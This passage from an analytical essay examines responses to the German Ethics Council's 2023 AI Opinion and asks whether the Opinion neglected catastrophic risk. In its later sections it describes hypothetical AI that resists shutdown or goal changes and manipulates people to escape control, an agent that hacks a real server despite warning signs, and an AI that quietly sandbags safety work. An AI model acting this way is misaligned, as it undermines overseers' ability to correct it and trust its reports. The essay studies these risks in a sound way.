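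The Council could answer that it was thinking mainly of complex treatment, where it says patients particularly need a personal counterpart. That would be sensible, but the ban would then cover much less than its wording suggests. The Council already had difficulty applying the ban in 2023 to psychotherapy apps, which by its own account had in some cases largely or completely replaced therapists. It worried about quality, privacy and patients' emotional ties to the apps, but it also saw that they could reach people who would otherwise get therapy too late or never. None of its nine medical recommendations mentions them.

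### Critics and admirers

Press comment began at once. Andrian Kreye of the Süddeutsche Zeitung took the main message to be that AI must remain a tool under human control, according to *Ethikrat*, Perlentaucher's online digest of press comment on the Council. That is a fair summary of the report's philosophy, but it leaves out whose options AI reduces. AMAS, which scores jobseekers, is also a tool under human control, yet a low score can still limit a jobseeker's options.

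Björn Hayer welcomed the Opinion in the Frankfurter Rundschau and saw in it the legacy of the Enlightenment. He cited the media theorist Marshall McLuhan for the idea that AI should extend human action, for instance in evaluating large amounts of data. The Spiegel columnist Sascha Lobo was critical. According to Perlentaucher, Hayer has far more confidence in people than in machines, and Lobo does not. A reader who shares Lobo's view might object that the Council underrates machines, which has some force against its forecasts about AI but less against its test, because the rule about superior medical AI presupposes that machines will sometimes do better than people.

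Armin Grunwald presented the Opinion to the British and French ethics councils in London in September 2023. One worry in the discussion was that widespread use of AI could reduce the variety of language and art. The test is hard to apply here, because each writer who uses a chatbot may gain options while everyone's writing becomes more alike. The Council asks for attention to collective as well as individual effects but offers no method for combining them.

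In January 2026 the media scholar Roberto Simanowski, in *Fortschrittsfalle KI* ("AI, the Progress Trap"), returned to the Opinion's question of whether technology follows purposes that people set or has its own momentum, to which they must adapt. The Council had answered that both happen at once. Simanowski puts far more weight on momentum. He writes that someone with a hammer is always looking for nails, and that people will sooner or later automate whatever they can. He draws on McLuhan too, but for the power of media to impose their demands on unsuspecting users.

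Simanowski's main example is a plan to have bots reply to hateful comments on social media. Volunteers in the German initiative #Ichbinhier already do this by hand. He objects that if bots took over, people would have no reason to listen to a reply, and the volunteers would no longer feel like committed citizens.

The Council's test would detect that loss if someone applied it before the bots were running. Simanowski thinks that hardly anyone is asking such questions and that society is proceeding without a plan. The Council knew that authorship can shrink gradually without anyone intending it, and it recommended timely evaluation of how systems work in practice. That recommendation works well for a hospital that buys a diagnostic program, but less well for a chatbot that millions of people start using on their own, because no single institution makes the decision that the test is supposed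 to guide.

### Industry, parliament and the law

Very little response from industry is documented. The IDW, the institute of Germany's auditors, welcomed the Opinion. Auditors have an interest in it, since the Council calls for testing, certification and auditing of medical AI. No comparable statement is known from Bitkom, the main association of the digital industry, from the KI Bundesverband, which represents AI companies, or from the large medical and teachers' organisations. Companies may have stayed silent because the Council's toughest demands on business concern social media platforms, nearly all of which are run by American or Chinese firms.

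Politicians showed more interest, and almost all the groups in the Bundestag asked for a briefing, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat. Buyx spoke to the Social Democrats and the Left within ten days of publication, to the Greens in April and to the Christian Democrats in September. Simon briefed the Health Committee in July. The annual report lists no briefing for the liberal FDP, which was then in government, or for the far-right AfD. No party seems to have published a position on the Opinion.

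The Bundestag had an obvious occasion to use the Council's Opinion on 13 October 2023, when it debated the EU's AI Act for almost 70 minutes. The Christian Democrats wanted rules that left companies enough freedom, and the AfD warned that an overcomplicated law would benefit only China and the United States. The Left complained of loopholes for large technology companies. The three governing parties defended the Act's principle of matching obligations to risk. *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), parliament's own summary of the debate, does not mention the Council, although Buyx had met the Christian Democrats only weeks before. The summary may have omitted a passing mention, but the Opinion was evidently not central to the debate.

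The Act and the Opinion both set stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm. This similarity is not evidence that the Opinion influenced the Act, because the Act had already been proposed when the Council was writing.

German health law moved closer to what the Council wanted, though it is hard to credit the Opinion with the change. The Council had argued that overly strict readings of data protection law could obstruct patient care and research, and it wanted new ways to use data for the common good. On 14 December 2023 the Bundestag passed a law that makes health data easier to use for research, a month after Buyx answered the Health Committee's questions about the bill. But the government was already preparing the bill when the Opinion appeared, and the Council had been recommending better use of health data since 2017.

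The Opinion may have influenced a document of the Landtag NRW, the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia. The document says that AI in public administration must not undercut "sozialprofessionelle Interaktionen", the professional dealings between social workers and the people they help. The Council makes nearly the same demand in nearly the same words in its eighth recommendation on administration. The phrase is unusual enough to make borrowing plausible, though the passage does not name the Council. Like the Opinion, the passage also says that digitalisation must not be an end in itself, but German politicians of every party say that.

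## Did the report overlook catastrophic risk?

The Council's test assumes that people can take a task back from a machine if the handover goes badly. Researchers who warn of catastrophic risk doubt that this will always be possible with AI that outdoes people at most intellectual work. The Council set that subject aside before beginning its main argument.

### What page 117 leaves out

The Deutscher Ethikrat sets aside AGI and superintelligence in a sentence on page 117 of the Opinion and gives no reason there. The footnote on the singularity shows that the Council knew of the idea of losing control of AI but used it only to define a word.

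Read strictly, the sentence excludes only two terms. The Council could still have discussed very capable systems as broad AI, which doesn't require a mind. But it wrote only one sentence about the future of broad AI, in which it describes systems that combine language with other skills, perhaps in a robot, and it doesn't discuss there what could go wrong.

"Mensch und Maschine" changes its definition of strong AI. On page 116 the term means AI that resembles people or even exceeds their abilities. By page 123 the Council defines it as AI that has a mind, and no longer mentions exceeding human abilities. A reader could easily conclude that a machine without a mind cannot get out of control, although the Council never says so.

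### Infrastructure, misuse and control

Three of the ten overarching topics in Part III come closer to catastrophic risk. One of these, the seventh topic, is dependence on infrastructure. People build power grids and networks for their own purposes, then arrange their lives around them until they can hardly do without them. The Council expects a new kind of dependence if AI helps to run this infrastructure, because people would also be relying on systems that are partly black boxes. The internet has connected infrastructures that were once separate, so an attack or a technical failure can spread much further than before.

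The Council comes closest to describing a catastrophe when it writes that severe economic crises and a collapse of state order are "not impossible" and calls for strategies for digital blackouts. The recommendation that follows is milder. In it, the Council calls for more attention to resilience, less dependence on single providers and easier switching between services. The example it develops most fully is Twitter after Elon Musk bought it.

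Under the eighth topic, the Council discusses dual use, the possibility that criminals or terrorists turn a useful technology to deliberate harm. It gives the mild example of Singapore using data from a COVID-19 contact-tracing app in police investigations. In its broader recommendation, the Council says that planners of technologies with large effects or wide distribution must consider long-term consequences and dual-use potential from the start of development. This clearly covers language models. A company that followed the recommendation would have to ask, before training a model, whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The Council does not say who should check the answer, or what should happen if it is yes.

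The tenth topic has "control" in its title, which the Council uses to mean that people supervise AI and hold its makers and users to account. It argues that they can do this without fully understanding the system. A manufacturer can bear full responsibility for a program whose workings it cannot explain, but must then justify why the opacity is acceptable. Opacity might be acceptable in cancer software because the software is more accurate than the alternatives, while an authority that has to give complete reasons for a sensitive decision might have to do without an opaque program. The Council does not discuss control in the sense of being able to stop or correct a system that is working against people's wishes.

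The report only partly overlooks catastrophic risk, which includes both misuse and loss of control. The Council offers a usable principle for misuse but almost nothing on loss of control.

### Two open letters

Loss of control was in the news within days of the report's publication. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public on 29 March, according to Roberto Simanowski's *Narrative der Weltbeglückung* (Blätter, 2023). More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Popular Science published *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, which quotes the signatories' complaint about a race to build "ever more powerful digital minds". That wording was open to the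 kind of objection the Council makes, because it attributes minds to software when the worry is about power.

Holger Hoos, an AI researcher who holds a Humboldt professorship in Germany, signed the letter. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, he said he wanted to use the pause to understand the weaknesses of current systems and work out which rules would minimise the risks. Urs Gasser, an expert on technology governance at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), also wanted better oversight, but he opposed a pause in TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023). He thought the letter distracted from important questions, and he proposed a technical inspection agency for AI.

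The second text, of 30 May 2023, is a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, another American organisation. Graphic News' *Experten der Künstlichen Intelligenz warnen vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2023) prints it in full. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks. It contains no call to stop anything. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. The explanatory text, printed in Blätter's *Wenn die KI weiter fortgeschritten ist, könnte sie katastrophale oder existenzielle Risiken* (2023), mentions bias, misinformation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons before catastrophic risk.

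### Danger without a mind

The objection that the Opinion overlooked catastrophic risk applies a general criticism, which no critic is known to have published against the Council by name. The closest example is a March 2024 interview, *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* ("Artificial intelligence out of control?"). Reinhard Heil, who studies the consequences of technology at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), interviewed Karl von Wendt, who took his doctorate on AI in 1988 and writes novels as Karl Olsberg. Von Wendt complained that Germany hardly took the risks of AI seriously. Heil answered that several bodies, including the Ethics Council, had studied them intensively, but he agreed that uncontrollable AI received less attention.

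Von Wendt's argument requires a machine to have a goal and be able to include itself in its plans, but not to feel or understand anything. Suppose a company tells such a system to keep a computer network running. The system works out that its plan could fail if somebody switches it off, so preventing this becomes a step in the plan, as it would under almost any other goal. The same holds for stopping people from changing the goal and for gaining influence. Von Wendt calls these instrumental goals. A chess program protects its queen for the same sort of reason and needs no feelings to do so, and the Council itself writes that such programs are now clearly better than people.

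He also thinks human intelligence is a misleading yardstick. A system might be unable to fry an egg and still be good enough at manipulating people or computers to escape control. The Council, by contrast, thought generally intelligent behaviour would need a humanoid robot.

The weak point in the argument is the inference that a system with a goal will pursue it against all resistance. Von Wendt conceded that GPT-4 could not plan in this way, but he considers a conflict with people almost inevitable once a system can. Developers might, however, train systems to accept correction, or to drop a task when its side effects become serious. Much depends on whether they can do so reliably, which philosophy alone can't settle.

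The argument also affects the Council's rule that people must make the final decision. "We insist that people continue to have the final word", Armin Grunwald said in a press release that Helmholtz republished, dated 24 March 2023. Insisting on this may be enough when software makes a recommendation and a doctor decides, but it achieves nothing against a system that people cannot stop. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned of uncontrollable AI for years, told the business daily Handelsblatt (2026) that people who built such systems would lose any say over their own existence, as chimpanzees have lost theirs to humans. He wants companies to prove first that their systems are safe, though he admits that "safe" is hard to define for AI.

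None of this was new in 2023, even in German. In *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2015), Mannino, Althaus and colleagues, including the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had argued that risks on this scale deserve to be taken very seriously even if their probability is low. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction corresponds to eight million expected deaths. One can object that nobody knows how to measure that chance, and that this arithmetic lets any imaginable disaster outweigh harms that are certain. That is a good reason not to let the subject dominate a report on schools and hospitals, but it doesn't justify setting the subject aside in one sentence of a long report on the basic relation between people and machines.

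### The companies behind the machines

According to Judith Simon's slides for a Council event in December 2023 (Simon 2023, *KI Im Klassenzimmer*), the Council finished the Opinion's content in November 2022, four months before the first letter. This timing excuses the Council for not answering the letters, but not for leaving out an older debate.

The report's mandate is a better defence. Wolfgang Schäuble had asked for philosophical groundwork, and the Council applied it to fields in which AI was already affecting people. At the launch, the Council asked how handing tasks over to machines changes the options of other people, above all "those about whom decisions are made". For example, if developers train skin-cancer software mainly on pictures of light skin, patients with darker skin may be misdiagnosed more often. The Council could examine present harms like this without estimating how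 likely superintelligence is.

In *KI ist ein sehr konservatives Instrument* (2023), an interview with the foreign-policy magazine IP, Simon, who led the working group, said she was torn about the first letter. She too had felt that AI development was overrunning everyone, and a pause button seemed good to her, "realistic or not". She knew some signatories from joint research but distrusted others, such as Musk, who had his own AI project. She did not share the fear that AI might take over the world. She called the second letter "absurd" because people who had pushed ChatGPT onto the market were behaving as if they had nothing to do with it. She and her interviewers mistakenly took the letter for another call for a moratorium.

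Her main concern is responsibility. She said Altman was treating AI as a force of nature when it was a product of his own firm. She repeated the charge as the Council's deputy chair, telling Theresa Sommer (2025) in *Denken bleibt Pflicht* that companies had released an unfinished system to see what would happen and had then stirred up fear of AI. She called this doubly negligent. The charge fits the Council's philosophy, which holds that software can never bear responsibility in place of its makers.

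This argument casts more doubt on some of the signatories than on what they signed. A commercial motive might explain Altman's signature, but it hardly explains those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading AI researchers whom von Wendt cites in his interview with Heil. Von Wendt understands the mistrust of Altman and Musk but would rather discuss the arguments than anyone's motives. Fear of losing control does not excuse the companies either. The signatories of the first letter asked laboratories to stop, which makes sense only if the laboratories are responsible for what they build.

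In Blätter, Simanowski reports a related criticism that talk of a power struggle between people and AI distracts from existing problems, such as badly paid data workers and the power of technology firms. It may well have distracted the press, but lawmakers addressed both kinds of concern in the EU's AI Act. The act covers everyday uses such as hiring and credit, and in December 2023 negotiators added duties for makers of general-purpose models that carry systemic risks. These companies must evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

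Buyx at first sounded more receptive to the warnings than Simon. TUM's *Discussion about Artificial Intelligence*, an undated note on two television appearances, evidently refers to the May statement. According to the note, she took the developers' warnings as a wake-up call and wanted society to agree on red lines, including that AI should not replace people. She also described AI as developing "to a certain extent, on its own", which is close to the language Simon objected to.

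After leaving the Council, Buyx told an audience in Heilbronn that the debate was "very hysterical", according to PresseBox. She called AI a dual-use technology like nuclear power, neither the best thing ever nor the greatest threat to humanity, and said machines "will remain machines". She also said the Council's unanimous answer to whether AI could surpass human intelligence was no, a claim that goes well beyond the text of the Opinion.

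In the same talk she said that an algorithm that can cure cancer can also develop 40,000 toxic bioweapons in six hours. She was probably thinking of an experiment that Fabio Urbina and colleagues published in 2022, in which drug-discovery software proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules. These were chemical rather than biological, and existed only on a computer. Her example still weakens her reassurance, because software that designs poisons is dangerous for what it can do, even though it remains a machine.

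It is not clear what Nida-Rümelin and Grunwald thought of the two letters.

### Where the question went after 2023

In its annual report, the Deutscher Ethikrat wrote that a single topic had seldom shaped a year's ethical debates as strongly as AI did in 2023. Its own programme moved on to other questions. Deutscher Ethikrat's *Infobrief 02/23* (2023) covers an autumn conference on the metaverse, with 150 guests in the room and more than 2,000 online, and an event on AI in schools. An online event in June 2024, held in the gap between the old Council and the new one, built on the Opinion, and the Deutscher Ethikrat (2024) issued a brochure for it.

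The new Council's work on digital technology has concerned children (Deutscher Ethikrat, *Schutz, Teilhabe und Befähigung von Kindern und Jugendlichen in der digitalen Welt*, 2026). The Council is also preparing an Opinion on long-term care (Deutscher Ethikrat, *Langzeitpflege*). The headlines in Presseportal's *16 News von Deutscher Ethikrat* (2026) include social media, democracy and a new appointment. The Council does not seem to have taken up frontier AI in any of these years.

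Outside the Council, Heil led a project at the KIT in 2024 and 2025 on whether AI could escape control and threaten humanity's existence, funded by the Federal Ministry of Education and Research. According to ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, the plan was to assess the arguments in the literature and then survey experts. In 2026 the project published a review of the unstated assumptions behind such fears. By then, von Wendt's complaint that Germany hardly took the subject seriously was less true, though it still applies to the Council.

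### Harm that nobody intended

In his interview with Heil, von Wendt compared giving an AI a task to hiring someone to build a house. Clients may not explain exactly what they want, builders may prefer to do as little as possible for the money, and defects often appear only years later. He thinks all three problems are worse with AI, because people understand it far less well than they understand each other and cannot take it to court. The Council would agree that an AI cannot be taken to court, and would look for the people responsible.

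Suppose a company tests how well an AI system can break into computers. The engineers tell it that the targets are simulated, but they have connected it to the internet by mistake, and it breaks into a stranger's server. Nobody intended this, but much of the blame lies with the people whose faulty set-up exposed a real server. The Council's way of sharing responsibility among those who build, commission and oversee a system handles this part well. But suppose the system also carried on despite signs that the server was real, when a human security tester who saw them ought to have stopped and asked. A correct set-up would have kept the attack within the simulation, but it would not have corrected this flaw in the system.

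The example also shows a gap in the rule about the final decision. The rule suits programs that only make recommendations, but the system in the test is an agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps by itself. An agent may do damage before a person reviews the result. The explanatory text to the extinction statement, in Blätter, contains a similar warning that agents are increasingly able to cause harm on their own, even though people are involved in using AI.

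The second case resembles the hidden defect in a house. A laboratory uses an AI system to look for dangerous faults in other systems. The AI does this less well than it could, and nothing in its results shows this.

Negligence is harder to find here, at least if the laboratory took reasonable care to monitor the system and the monitors missed the problem, because it is hard to say what the staff should have done differently. Once they discover the problem, relying on the system without further checks would be negligent, even if they cannot find the cause.

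This case also concerns who has the final say. An assistant who quietly does poor work takes part of the decision away from the person in charge, who may never find out. Refusing the task openly would leave the decision with that person.

Invented cases cannot show how likely such harm is, and neither of these involves what von Wendt fears most, a system that resists attempts to switch it off. They do illustrate why the danger need not depend on a mind. Even if neither system intended anything, as the Council can maintain, the stranger would still have an intruder on the server and the laboratory would still have missed dangerous faults.

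If applied to such cases, the Council's own principle about opaque systems would require the laboratory to justify using a system with a fault whose cause it had not found. This requirement is close to Russell's demand that companies prove safety first, and it is consistent with Simon's view that AI is somebody's product. The Council illustrated the principle with cancer diagnosis and decisions by public authorities, where the worst outcome is a grave wrong to one person at a time.
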